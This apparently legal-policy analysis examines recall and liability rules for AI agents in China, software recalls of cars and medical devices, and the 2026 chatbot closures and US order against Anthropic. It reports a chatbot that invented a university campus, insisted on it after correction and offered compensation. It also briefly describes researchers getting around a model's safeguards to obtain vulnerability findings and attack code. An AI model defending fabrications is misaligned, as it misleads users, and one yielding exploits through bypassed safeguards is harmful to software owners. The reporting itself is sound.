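The broadest recall duty is in article 1206 of the Civil Code. A producer or seller that discovers a defect in a product already on the market must promptly take measures such as stopping sales, warning users and recalling the product. If it acts too late or does too little, it is liable for the additional harm. If it recalls the product, it must also pay users' necessary costs, such as postage.

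A producer can be liable for additional harm even when it is exempt from liability for the defect itself. Producers are normally liable for defective products even without fault, but the Product Quality Law exempts them if the defect was undetectable with the scientific knowledge available when the product went on sale. Suppose a phone's built-in agent occasionally pays a bill twice, and the maker can rely on this exemption. Users lose 200,000 yuan before the maker learns of the fault on 1 March, and another 600,000 before it sends out a repair on 1 May. The maker may owe nothing for the first loss, but it would owe whatever part of the second a prompt repair would have prevented. If a producer's failure to act causes death or serious damage to health, victims can also claim punitive damages under article 1207.

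Article 1206 gives no role to regulators, so victims have to enforce it in court. Regulators can act under the Consumer Rights Protection Law. Under article 19, a business that finds a dangerous defect in its goods or services must immediately report it to the authorities, tell consumers, and take measures that can include a recall or stopping the service. If the authorities establish the danger themselves, article 33 requires them to order such measures. A business that refuses or delays can be fined up to ten times its illegal gains, or up to 500,000 yuan if it had none, and may lose its business licence in serious cases.

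The consumer law covers services as well as goods, so it applies to a hosted agent whether or not the agent is a product. However, the detailed recall procedure covers only products.

### How a recall starts

SAMR's Interim Provisions on the Administration of Consumer Product Recalls, in force since January 2020, set out the recall procedure. They define a defect as an unreasonable danger to people or property that is common to a batch, model or category of product because of its design, manufacture or warnings. Recall measures include better warnings, repair, replacement and return. Guangdong province's recall rules (*广东省消费品召回管理办法*) use the same definitions.

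Software easily meets one part of the definition, since every copy of a version contains the same fault. Danger to people or property is harder to establish. An agent that pays bills twice probably endangers property. An agent that deletes family photographs is a less certain case, because the Civil Code leaves the protection of data to other laws. An agent that produces banned political content endangers neither people nor property, so SAMR could not treat it as defective under these rules, even if the CAC considered it a problem product under clause 11.

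The producer must first investigate a possible defect and, if it confirms one, start a recall immediately. If the defect has caused or could cause death, serious injury or major property loss, the producer must report it to the provincial market regulator within two working days. If the producer does not investigate properly, SAMR or the provincial regulator can investigate and notify the producer to recall the product. The producer then has ten working days to object. If it neither objects nor complies, or if the regulator confirms the defect after considering the objection, the regulator orders the recall.

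A producer that defies the order faces the penalties in the consumer law. Lapses in reporting or record keeping carry a fine of only 10,000 to 30,000 yuan, which the regulator can impose only after the producer has missed a deadline to correct them.

Regulators prompt most consumer product recalls in China. Of the 1,081 recalls in 2025, which covered 8.236 million items, 970 followed investigations by market regulators, according to GMT8 Press' *Last year, our country implemented a total of 1081 consumer product recalls* (2026). In *Research on the Collaborative Governance Mechanism of Consumer Product Recall*, 李, 朱 and 张 (2026) modelled the bargaining between a regulator that wants to protect the public and a company that wants to limit its losses. They found that official talks with the company can overcome its information advantage, but regulators without enough technical ability get too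 few recalls, and public pressure can produce too many.

The information gap would be larger for agents. An inspector can buy a kettle and test it until it overheats. To reproduce a double payment by an agent, the inspector might need the user's exact set-up, and the company holds most of the records.

Recent changes to recall law have not addressed software. SAMR's *食品召回管理办法* (2026), issued in January 2026 and effective from 1 December, covers only food. SAMR also consulted on revising the Product Quality Law in October 2023, but the revision does not appear to have become law.

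### Is an agent a product?

The Product Quality Law defines a product as something processed or manufactured for sale. The Civil Code uses the word without defining it. Neither law mentions software, and the May guidelines describe agents as both products and services, so lawyers have to argue from general principles.

*人工智能产品责任的立法更新*, a Chinese law article on updating product liability for AI, argues that a product need not be tangible, that even the information an AI system produces can sometimes be a product, and that courts should distinguish products from services type by type. Courts would consider an agent's instructions, how it learns and how its maker updates it when judging whether it is unreasonably dangerous. The article also proposes a duty to monitor products after release, partly to limit the exemption from liability for undetectable defects. This duty would suit agents because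 many of their faults appear only after thousands of people have used them.

Courts have so far been reluctant to treat generative AI this way. In June 2025, a user asked a chatbot about university admissions, and it described a campus that did not exist. 宋 and 王 (2026) recount in *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* that the chatbot stood by its answer after the user corrected it. It offered 100,000 yuan in compensation if it was wrong and suggested suing at the Hangzhou Internet Court. The user sued there for 9,999 yuan. Liang, of the law firm Gowling WLG, reports that the court dismissed the case in January 2026 and that the judgment is final.

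The court treated the chatbot as a service and required proof of fault. It reasoned that such a service has no specific use against which to check its quality, that its text is not usually highly dangerous, and that the provider cannot foresee or control every answer. It also thought that liability without fault could hold back the industry.

Some scholars also prefer a fault standard. Zhu Xiaofeng's study of false personal information generated by AI, *论人工智能生成错误个人信息的侵权责任* (2026), would generally require the victim to prove fault. Where the provider is liable as a handler of personal information, Zhu would presume fault and let the provider rebut the presumption.

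The Hangzhou court's reasons apply less well to agents. A travel-booking agent has a specific use, and a tester can check whether it buys the right ticket. The agent also spends its owner's money directly, whereas the applicant in Hangzhou could look up the campus before acting on the chatbot's answer. The provider can't foresee everything the agent will do but can cap payments or require approval. A court could therefore accept the Hangzhou judgment and still decide that some agents are products.

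### The Supreme People's Court's opinion

The Supreme People's Court (2026) published *最高人民法院关于依法审理涉人工智能纠纷案件的意见*, a 24-article opinion on how courts should handle AI disputes, on 7 September 2026. The opinion is a judicial policy document and ranks below a formal judicial interpretation. Zhao explains in *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes* that such documents create no new law, but judges give them considerable weight in practice.

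Commentators, including Sun Haoliang (2026) in *规则转译*, say that the opinion sets a fault standard for generative AI and a stricter one for AI in physical products. Sun, a vice-president of Northwest University of Political Science and Law, writes that product liability covers AI in a physical object, such as a self-driving car. Courts should consider such a product's nature and purpose, its ability to learn on its own and how far the user controls it when deciding whether it is defective. Sun treats generative AI separately because it mainly produces digital information and does not directly injure anyone.

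This is broadly right, but article 3 of the opinion makes fault the default for all AI, physical or digital, unless a statute provides for liability without fault or presumes fault. The stricter standard for devices therefore comes from existing product law. Under Sun's reading, installed programs would remain under the fault standard because they have no physical carrier of their own.

The standard matters less once a provider knows about a defect. If the defect is in a device, article 1206 already requires the provider to act. For generative AI, article 7 of the opinion lets a person whose reputation, privacy or similar rights the AI has violated notify the provider, with initial evidence and proof of identity. If the provider does not promptly take necessary measures, such as stopping the AI from generating the content, it is liable for the harm. Cheng Zijiao (2026) reports in *最高法为AI划红线，划出创新的确定性*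 that Zhou Jiahai, head of the court's research office, justified the rule by saying that a provider cannot check every answer in advance but can act once it has been told.

A provider could be liable even before it receives a notice. The court's newspaper reports in *技术不是“免责牌”，人工智能提供者需承担更多社会责任* (2026) that the judges who reviewed the draft did not rule out using article 1197 of the Civil Code against providers that ignore obvious violations. That article makes an online service jointly liable if it knew or should have known that a user was violating someone's rights through the service and did nothing.

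Article 7 does not cover an agent that pays bills twice, because the harm is to property rather than to reputation or privacy. The general fault test in article 3 would apply, whose listed factors include the precautions a provider took and what was technically possible. If engineers reported the double payments in March and could have added a check within a day, a provider that waited until May to add it would very probably be at fault.

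The user would still have to prove this, and the best evidence would be in the provider's logs and internal messages. The opinion also helps with this problem. Cheng writes that if a party refuses without good reason to produce evidence it holds, the court may accept the other side's account of what that evidence would show.

Even a successful claim for damages is a poor substitute for a recall, because it compensates only the people who sue and may leave the fault in everyone else's copy of the software.

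### Device, installed program and hosted service

The table shows how current law would apply to a consumer agent with the double-payment fault in each of three forms. The last two answers are inferences, since no court or regulator appears to have ruled on such a case.

| Form of the agent | Is it a product? | What the authorities could require now | What a new rule would have to add |
|---|---|---|---|
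| Built into a phone | Yes, as part of the phone | A recall, probably by software update | Little beyond tests and deadlines suited to software |
| Installed by the user | Disputed | Warnings and an end to supply; a recall only if they treat it as a product | A statement that software counts as a product |
| Hosted by the provider | Probably not | Warnings and a stop to the service | A duty to repair the agent and put right what it has done |

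An agent built into a phone is the easiest case because the buyer receives one product, and the phone is defective whether the fault is in its battery or its code. The Supreme People's Court takes the same approach to cars. The producer or seller bears product liability if a defective vehicle causes an accident, and National Business Daily reports that this includes cars with driver assistance. The phone maker would have to carry out the recall even if another company wrote the agent, so it needs a contract that requires that company to repair the agent.

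An installed program resembles a product in most practical respects. It has a maker and a version number, and each user's copy can stay faulty until someone updates it. But many agents are free, and the Product Quality Law covers things made "for sale". A company that gives away an agent to sell subscriptions would have trouble arguing that no sale is involved, while a volunteer who publishes code could argue this much more easily.

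The Supreme People's Court has also been lenient towards open-source developers. Courts may find a developer not liable if it provides open-source modules for free and discloses their functions and safety risks, according to *以人为本智能向善* (2026), another article in the court's newspaper. This rule is in the opinion's section on intellectual property, so it may not protect a developer whose code empties a bank account. The article on updating product liability argues that a separate open-source defence is unnecessary.

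The provider of a hosted agent can repair a fault for every user at once, so users have nothing to send back. Dealing with what the agent has already done is harder. If a payment agent has made duplicate payments, for example, ordering the provider to stop the service would not return users' money. *论生成式人工智能服务提供者侵权损害赔偿* (Xu Wei, 2025) proposes that providers send a correction to users who have seen a false statement. This remedy could be adapted for a payment agent by having the provider find every duplicate payment in the logs, tell the people affected and refund them.

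SAMR could probably extend its recall procedure to consumer software and services by amending the Interim Provisions, because article 19 of the consumer law already covers both goods and services. The regulator would then have to define what counts as repairing a service and decide how far back a company must search its logs.

A planned mandatory standard could make defects easier to establish. In 2026 the Standardization Administration ordered work on basic safety requirements for agent applications (国家标准委, 2026). Under the Product Quality Law, a product that fails a national safety standard counts as defective, so once the standard is in force, a regulator could check an agent against it instead of arguing that the agent is unreasonably dangerous. This would help most with agents in devices, because an agent would still have to count as a product.

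None of this would provide a recall procedure for the uses that clause 11 classes as sensitive. SAMR's provisions cover only products that people buy for daily life, most of which are in the lower tier. They don't cover a hospital's triage agent, although separate recall rules apply if it counts as a medical device. No such rules cover the regional bank's loan agent. If a court considered that agent a product, its supplier would have a duty under article 1206, but the bank would have to sue to enforce that duty. To order a recall from all 41 banks that use the agent, the authorities would need a new rule that covers software sold to businesses and specifies whether SAMR or the financial regulator is in charge.

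## Recalls of software in cars and medical devices

China has separate recall rules for cars and medical devices, and both allow a company to carry out a recall by updating software. A carmaker files a plan with SAMR, tells the owners, sends the new version to the cars and reports its progress. These rules are the closest working precedents for recalling an agent, although an update doesn't always fix the problem. In the United States, the robotaxi company Waymo twice installed a recall fix in its cars, which later made similar mistakes.

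### When an update counts as a recall

Carmakers often update a car's software over the air, without a visit to a garage. Most of these updates add features or fix small annoyances. In China, an update counts as a recall if it removes a defect. A defect in a car can be a breach of a safety standard or a shared, unreasonable danger, which also counts as a defect in other consumer products. If one download adds a new menu and corrects brakes that engage too late, only the brake correction is a recall.

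The procedure comes from the State Council's regulation on defective cars and the measures that implement it. SAMR confirmed in November 2020 that carmakers must follow it when they fix a defect over the air. It has four steps:

1. The carmaker files a recall plan with SAMR within five working days of confirming the defect. The plan identifies the cars, the danger and the remedy.
2. It publishes the recall within five working days of filing and contacts each owner within 30, by registered letter or another effective method. It must also explain how to avoid harm until the repair.
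3. It sends the update free of charge.
4. It reports progress to SAMR every three months and submits a final report within 15 working days of finishing.

Filing a plan does not mean SAMR has approved it. Each recall gets a number that owners and officials can look up. Toyota's Chinese company, for example, filed recall S2026M0090V in August 2026 and started it immediately, according to 青橙融媒's *超700万辆被召回！蒙A车主赶紧自查* (2026), a reprint of SAMR's notices. If an update fails to remove the defect or creates a new one, the carmaker must recall the cars again.

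A carmaker might well prefer to fix a defect in a routine update without announcing it. Owners would get the same code, but someone who had crashed a month earlier would not learn that a defect might have contributed, and SAMR would have no plan to check the results against. The penalties for concealment are therefore high. A carmaker that hides a defect or defies a recall order can be fined 1% to 10% of the value of the defective cars. For 100,000 cars worth 200,000 yuan each, the fine would be 200 million to 2 billion yuan.

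### Xiaomi's recall of September 2025

On 19 September 2025 the State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR) announced that the phone and car maker Xiaomi was recalling 116,887 standard-edition SU7 electric cars. Xiaomi built the cars between 6 February 2024 and 30 August 2025, according to a translation of SAMR's notice, *Partial vehicles with L2 assisted driving pose safety hazards* (2025). Caixin Global (2025) reported that the recall covered about a third of all SU7s sold and was Xiaomi's biggest since it launched the model.

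The defect was in the highway driver-assistance system, a "level 2" system that steers, accelerates and brakes but needs the driver to watch the road and take over. 界面新闻's *Xiaomi recalls 116,887 SU7 EVs over highway assist safety risk* explains that in rare extreme situations some cars might not recognise a hazard, warn the driver or respond well enough, making a collision more likely if the driver did not step in. The remedy was a free over-the-air update. SAMR divided the recall by model into groups of 98,462 and 18,425 cars.

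In March 2025, three people died when an SU7 crashed at a highway construction site. Its driver-assistance system had been steering shortly before. Two days before the recall, the MIIT published a draft safety standard for such systems. One of its tests is set at a highway construction site and resembles the crash, according to Yicai Global's *Xiaomi Auto to Recall Third of Delivered SU7 Amid ADAS Safety Risks*. If such a test became mandatory, SAMR could use it as a fixed measure for judging later defects.

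Xiaomi described the update in much milder terms than the regulator did. In its notice, SAMR gave the risk of a collision as the reason for the update. Xiaomi, in a statement quoted in Notebookcheck's *Xiaomi recalls 117,000 SU7 electric sedans* (2025), called it a way "to ensure optimal system performance, particularly in extreme scenarios". An owner who read only that sentence could reasonably have put off the update.

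Xiaomi was also rolling out its autumn update, version 1.10.0, which covered driver assistance, the cabin and safety features, according to ChinaEVHome's *Xiaomi Recalls Over 110,000 SU7 Standard Edition EVs, Pushes Autumn OTA Upgrade* (2025). If the recall repair was part of that version, owners had to accept new features to get it. Bundling the two is convenient for the carmaker, but new features can bring new faults, and owners who dislike them may refuse the repair.

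A recall's progress is fairly easy to measure because a connected car can report which software version it runs. If 95% of the recalled SU7s had installed the correction after three months, Xiaomi would still have about 5,800 cars to reach, some parked underground without a signal and others whose owners kept postponing the installation. Xiaomi would know which cars these were and could write to or phone their owners.

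This was the SU7's second over-the-air recall of the year. In January, Xiaomi had updated the parking assistance in about 30,000 of the cars, according to Yicai Global.

### Larger recalls in 2026

On 21 August 2026, carmakers in China recalled nearly eight million vehicles. Tesla accounted for more than 5.7 million of them. Xiao Lingyun, who heads the industrial products institute at SAMR's recall centre, attributed the recalls to safety defects that came with new technology (李, 2026, *8月有一天就召回近800万辆车*).

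Some of these faults were in hardware, which a software update can't redesign. Nearly three million of the Teslas had interior emergency door handles that could make it harder for people to escape, and several other carmakers recalled cars for the same reason. In July, the carmaker XPeng recalled 33,473 of its X9 cars for a hardware defect that an over-the-air update could not fix. Agents that run robots could also have hardware faults, but for an agent that only books flights or drafts letters, the remedy will nearly always be a change to software, settings or permissions.

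Judging by SAMR's figures, carmakers also seem to start recalls more readily than makers of other consumer products. By the end of 2025, China had carried out 3,265 car recalls covering 121 million vehicles. Investigations influenced only 662 of them, or about a fifth, though these covered 53% of the vehicles. For other consumer products, about nine in ten recalls in 2025 followed an investigation. The heavy fines probably explain part of the difference. Carmakers may also act more readily because they know SAMR can find every car they have sold.

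Xiao also acknowledged that defects in connected cars are "invisible, digital and hard to reproduce". Carmakers mostly test against standards, which do not cover every situation that drivers meet. The recall centre is therefore building tools to reconstruct dangerous situations from data. SAMR also uses a regulatory "sandbox", in which carmakers try out new technology under supervision before wide use. Xiao said this had led to improvements in more than two million cars.

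### Waymo's recalls in the United States

Waymo's recalls show what a company can do while it has no fix, and how a fix can fail. Waymo owns its robotaxis, so it can update or restrict every car without asking anybody.

| Date of filing | Cars | What the cars did wrong | State of the fix at filing |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 3,067 | Stopped for a school bus, then drove on while its lights were still flashing | Already in every car |
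| June 2026 | 3,871 | Entered freeway construction zones and continued at speed | Installed later that month |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Entered closed freeway lanes and kept driving | None |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Did not stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand | Already installed |

Waymo filed the two November recalls on the same day, shortly after California barred its cars from freeways (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*). The recall over closed lanes followed eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from any of them. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* mentions a report that put the recalls at 3,871 cars,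 but that is the number from June and is probably out of date.

Waymo took its cars off freeways across the country while its engineers worked on the closed-lane problem, but kept them running on city streets. At the end of November, this restriction was still the only remedy. It prevented the dangerous situation, but riders lost the faster route to the airport.

Waymo had used the same approach earlier in the year for flooded roads. By 20 April every affected car had new maps and stricter limits on driving in bad weather. In its letter acknowledging the recall, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car safety regulator, still recorded the final remedy as "not supplied" and required an amended report that described one. This seems a sensible way to handle a fault that engineers don't yet understand, because the public learns of the danger early, the company reduces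 it immediately, and the regulator keeps the file open until there is a repair.

China's rules allow something similar, because a carmaker must tell owners how to avoid harm until their cars are repaired. But because Chinese owners control their cars, a carmaker has to ask them not to use a driver-assistance system, or disable it remotely and face their complaints, while Waymo can stop sending its own cars onto freeways.

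Waymo installed its school-bus software fix in all its cars between 5 and 17 November 2025, before it filed the recall, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). By the usual measure, the recall was therefore complete on the day it began. However, Wilson (2026) reported in *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus* that the cars continued to pass stopped school buses. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked. Most of the reported incidents happened after the fix was installed, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*.

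The construction-zone recall took a similar course. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo said its cars had entered construction zones either because the software failed to recognise them or because it was avoiding another freeway hazard. Waymo installed new software between 16 and 29 June, and the cars returned to freeways on 25 June. In October they began entering closed lanes again. Waymo filed the later incidents as a separate defect, and the causes may differ, but a passenger or road worker would see little difference.

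These faults are hard to test for because they are rare. If all 4,488 cars were in service from 1 October to 6 November, each car averaged about one closed-lane incident every 20,000 days. An inspector would have to drive ten cars for more than five years to expect to see one. The estimate is rough, since not every car uses freeways every day, but it explains why regulators want to recreate the dangerous situation instead of waiting for it to occur.

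### Recall classes and deadlines for medical devices

The medical device rules set stricter deadlines than the car rules and require a formal check on whether the recall worked. The rules are the China Food and Drug Administration's *Provisions for Administration of Medical Device Recall* (2017), which the agency's successor, the National Medical Products Administration (NMPA), now enforces. The consultancy Cisema noted in 2026 that they still govern device recalls. The remedies they list include software upgrades, warnings, repair, replacement, withdrawal and destruction, and the company may carry out a software upgrade where the device is.

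| Recall class | Danger | Deadline to notify distributors, hospitals and users |
|---|---|---|
| I | Serious harm to health, possible or actual | 1 day |
| II | Temporary or reversible harm, possible or actual | 3 days |
| III | Harm is unlikely, but the device still needs a recall | 7 days |

The deadlines are counted from the company's decision to recall. Recall classes are easy to confuse with device classes, which are numbered in the opposite direction. Under China's regulation on medical devices, a class III device has the highest risk, while a class III recall is the least serious kind. A high-risk heart monitor with a misprinted label could therefore be a class III device in a class III recall.

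The definition of a defect is also wider than for consumer products, because it includes any failure to meet mandatory standards or the company's registered technical specifications. If a company registers software as detecting 95% of a certain kind of tumour but the software detects only 88%, the regulator can treat it as defective without proving that it harmed a patient.

Suppose a company sells a program that reads heart traces to 30 hospitals, and it confirms that version 3.2 misses heart attacks in patients with pacemakers. In this Class I recall, the company notifies the hospitals within a day, immediately reports the recall to the provincial regulator, and files its investigation report and recall plan within five working days. The notice tells hospitals what to do, such as stopping use at once. After the last hospital has upgraded, the company has ten working days to assess the result,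 and the regulator has another ten to review the assessment. If version 3.3 still misses some of the heart attacks, the regulator can require another recall.

A hospital that discovers the fault first must stop using the program, tell the supplier, and report to both the drug regulator and the health authority. The fine for notifying customers late is small, at most 30,000 yuan, but a company that refuses an order to recall faces heavier penalties.

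The rules do not require the company to review results that the software produced before the recall. The program may already have labelled a patient's heart trace as normal, and installing version 3.3 will not change that result, so the hospital would have to find the affected patients itself. The closest requirement applies only to implants, for which the company must agree with the hospital and the patient on what treatment to suggest.

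### An American recall of a medical app

In 2024 the US company Tandem Diabetes Care recalled version 2.7 of an iPhone app that controls its insulin pumps. The app could crash and restart repeatedly, and the constant wireless traffic drained the pump's battery. If the pump then shut down, the patient stopped receiving insulin. The US Food and Drug Administration gave the recall its most serious classification. It covered 85,863 devices, and by 15 April 2024 the company had received 224 reports of injuries and no reports of deaths.

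The remedy was to install version 2.7.1 or later, and nobody had to return a pump. But the app ran on patients' own phones, so Tandem depended on them to read the notice and install the update, as Xiaomi depends on drivers. The version number helped here too, because patients could check it in the app to see whether they had the fix.

### Which hospital software is a medical device

These rules apply only to software that is a medical device. Under the test China's regulator set out for AI in 2021, software counts as a device if it processes data from medical devices, such as scans or heart traces, for a medical purpose. Software that supports a doctor's decision, for example by marking a suspected tumour, normally belongs in class III if the algorithm is new and class II if it is well established.

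The agent at Beijing Tiantan Hospital that drafts reports on brain scans would very probably be a medical device under this test. An agent that only books appointments would not, and neither would the office agent that writes letters to patients. The triage agent could send home someone having a heart attack, but it appears to fall outside the rules because what patients tell it about their symptoms is not data from a medical device. It would probably be covered if its supplier let it read the trace from a patient's heart monitor.

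The International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group of national regulators, instead considers how much a medical decision depends on the software and how serious the patient's condition is, according to APACMed's *SaMD classification policy recommendation* (2022). Software that ranks chest pain cases by urgency would score high on both. The Chinese test is easier to apply, because a company can tell quickly where its data comes from. But the source of the data is a poor guide to danger, since a conversation can do as much harm as a misread scan.

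### What these recalls depend on

Recalls of cars and medical devices depend on five conditions. The table applies these conditions to two agents, a voice assistant that the carmaker builds into a car and the triage agent, assuming the triage agent isn't a medical device.

| Condition | Assistant built into a car | Hospital triage agent |
|---|---|---|
| A named producer | Yes, the carmaker | Partly, since the supplier, the model's developer and the hospital each control a part |
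| A version number | Partly, if the model runs on a server | Partly, since hospitals can change its instructions and tools |
| A register of units | Yes, every car has an identification number | Only the supplier's list of customers |
| A regulator that can test the defect | Yes, SAMR, though its methods are still developing | No regulator clearly has this task |
| A way to measure completion | Yes, for software in the car | Yes if the supplier hosts it, otherwise only if hospitals report back |

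The version number is the weakest point in recalling the car assistant. Suppose the assistant sometimes opens the boot at 100 km/h because it misunderstands a request for "more air". If its language model runs on another company's server, that company could introduce the fault and remove it two days later without the version number in the car changing. SAMR could not then use that number to identify the defective product. The carmaker would have to record which model answered each request, and its contract would have to forbid the other company from changing the model without notice.

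The triage agent lacks more of the conditions, but the device rules would supply several of them. Companies that register a device must run systems for tracing and recalling it, according to Managing IP's *China amends its law on the supervision and administration of medical devices*. Inspectors could also use the NMPA's inspection guide for standalone medical software, which has been in force since 1 November 2026 and contains 203 items, 41 of them critical. If the agent were not classed as a device, the hospital and its supplier would have to write these arrangements into their contract.

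Waymo's experience is a reason to add a sixth condition, a way to measure whether the repair works. A company can count updated cars within days, but NHTSA took about a year to find out whether they still pass school buses. The triage agent's supplier could run the new version on old cases whose outcomes the hospital knows, including the heart attacks the agent missed. It would also have to keep checking the agent's results on new patients for months, because the most dangerous errors are too rare to appear in a short test.

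## Hosted AI withdrawn in 2026: Doubao, Qwen and Anthropic

The provider of a hosted agent can switch it off for every user at once. In the summer of 2026, the providers of three Chinese chatbots closed the features that let people build their own agents, two of them as new rules on AI companions came into force. In the United States, an export-control order led the AI company Anthropic to disable its two most advanced models within hours, and they stayed off for nearly three weeks. In both countries, users also lost services that the rules did not restrict.

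### The closures in China

ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen are two of China's largest consumer AI apps. Both offered ready-made agents and let users create their own by giving the chatbot a name, a set of skills and a way of speaking. The result could be a maths tutor, a writing assistant or a virtual boyfriend. Many of these agents only talked, so they might not meet the definition in the May guidelines, which requires an agent to carry out tasks.

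*Are we human?* (Chen, 2026) gives the dates in the Doubao and Qwen notices. The date for Yuanbao, Tencent's chatbot, comes from *Love, Simulated* (Roeingh, 2026).

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 30 June | Yuanbao closed its companion feature |
| 3 July | Doubao told users that its agents would go offline |
| 4 July | Qwen told users the same |
| 10 July | Qwen disabled humanlike agents and those that users had made |
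| 15 July | Doubao's agents and Qwen's remaining ones went offline, and the companion-service rules took effect |
| 15 October | Doubao users lost access to their old agent data |

Doubao's users had 12 days' notice, and some of Qwen's had six. Doubao then let people view and export their agents' details and conversations for three months, or move them to Maoxiang, another ByteDance app. Qwen's users lost their settings and past conversations when the agents closed.

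Accounts differ on what happened to Doubao's data after 15 October. Ma and Zhang reported that ByteDance would delete it permanently. Chen wrote that users could no longer see or recover it in the app, and that ByteDance would handle it under its privacy policy, which might allow the company to keep some of it. The Personal Information Protection Law generally requires a company to delete personal data when it stops providing the service, so the difference may be small in practice.

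Stanciuc (2026), in *China's AI companion rules force Doubao, Qwen shutdowns*, also reported that users complained about the lost chat histories. Roeingh describes people on the social network Rednote mourning agents they had modelled on dead relatives, and one user's anger that a "partner" of more than two years would disappear within ten days. Some parents were relieved. An export would have preserved what the agent wrote, but the user could talk to the agent again only if another app could recreate it.

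### The companion-service rules

The CAC issued the rules on 10 April with the NDRC, the MIIT, the Ministry of Public Security and SAMR, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins (2026). SAMR did not help issue the agent guidelines a month later.

The rules cover services that imitate a person's character, way of thinking and style of communication to provide sustained emotional interaction. Customer service, factual questions and answers, office assistance, education and research are exempt if they do not involve such interaction. A December 2025 draft would have covered humanlike AI in general, and AI Safety China expected the narrower final version to make compliance easier.

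A maths tutor that explains fractions is therefore exempt, but it may not be if it also tells a lonely pupil every evening that it missed her. The rules do not specify how long or intense the interaction has to be, so providers have to decide for themselves whether a product is covered.

Companion services may continue if they meet certain conditions. They may not offer minors a virtual partner or relative, and users under 14 need a guardian's consent. After two hours of continuous use, the service must show a reminder. Providers may not design a service to replace users' social lives or make them addicted.

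A provider must also carry out a security assessment and submit a report to the provincial cyberspace office. The law firm Han Kun (2026) lists five triggers:

- The provider launches a companion service or adds companion functions to an existing one.
- New technology changes the service substantially.
- The service reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users.
- The service may endanger national security or the public interest.
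- The CAC or another authority specifies some other circumstance.

The assessment has eight parts, including who uses the service and how the provider handles training data and protects children and elderly people. The user thresholds are low for an app of Doubao's size. Doubao had roughly 345 million monthly users, so its companion agents would have crossed the monthly threshold if one user in 3,450 talked to them.

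Fines range from 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, or up to 200,000 if the violation endangers life or health and causes actual harm. Those sums are trivial for ByteDance or Alibaba. The authorities can also suspend a service, which would cost a large provider far more.

### Product adjustment or compliance?

Doubao attributed its closure to "product function adjustments". Commentators have said the company was complying with the new rules. Liu Dingding, an internet analyst, told Ma and Zhang that the two companies might want to prevent people from misusing agents on their platforms and to spend less on a business with limited commercial prospects. Roeingh goes further and treats the closures as enforcement of the rules.

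The dates support the explanation that the companies closed their agents to comply with the rules. Doubao closed its agents on the day the rules took effect, and Qwen closed its humanlike agents five days earlier, before closing its others. But no regulator appears to have publicly ordered either closure, and the rules did not require the companies to remove tutors or office assistants.

They may have closed the whole feature because sorting the agents was difficult. If a platform had two million user-made agents and a reviewer needed two minutes for each, the review would take about 67,000 hours, or a year's work for 33 people. ByteDance could afford that, but a user could rewrite an approved tutor's instructions the next day and turn it into a virtual girlfriend.

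ByteDance stayed in the companion business by directing users to Maoxiang. A separate app makes it easier to apply age checks and usage reminders to the users who need them. But Roeingh notes that Maoxiang's privacy policy says only that the app "may" verify ages, so moving the agents there did not by itself protect children.

Platforms can also remove individual agents. On 26 June, Shanghai's internet regulator announced the removal of more than 14,000 agents that broke the rules, according to Ma and Zhang. The AI company MiniMax, for example, removed agents that helped people bet on sport, while its platform stayed open. Removing individual agents works better against gambling, which a reviewer can usually recognise, than against an emotional relationship that develops over months.

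None of these closures was a recall under the May guidelines. ByteDance and Alibaba withdrew a feature without announcing a defect or repairing anything, and clause 11 provides for recalls only in sensitive fields and key industries.

### The order to Anthropic

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos had fewer and went only to a small group of organisations for defensive work. Researchers at Amazon then got around some of Fable's safeguards. They got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that demonstrated an attack.

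On Friday 12 June, officials called Anthropic at 1 p.m. Washington time and told it to pull the models, according to Daily Sabah's *Trump admin reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to pull AI models*, citing Axios. The formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Kahn's *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026) reports that the company disabled both models late that evening. That was less than seven hours after the order.

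The order was an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department can use to tell a single company, confidentially, that it needs a licence for a particular export. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national, anywhere, access to the two models without a licence, and threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The ban covered Anthropic's foreign employees.

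Anthropic cut off all users, although Lutnick had not ordered a shutdown for Americans. The company explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal provisions that Lutnick relied on. The first, in the Export Control Reform Act, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second, in the export regulations, allows the Commerce Department to require a licence where an item might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown considers a worldwide licence requirement on these grounds unprecedented.

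It is doubtful whether using a hosted model counts as an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a user sends a question and receives an answer, but never sees the model's weights (the numbers that make it work) or source code. The department had traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these controls. The department's best counter-argument is probably that access allows distillation, in which a rival asks a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. But according to the essay, the regulations do not treat a merely possible transfer of technology as a release. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the order.

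S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, head of the department's export-control bureau, later told a congressional committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and were not required to. Anthropic accepts that a government should be able to block unsafe AI, but wants a transparent process set out in statute. Chinese regulators would also need a firmer legal basis than clause 11 to order the recall of an agent.

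### Products built on the models

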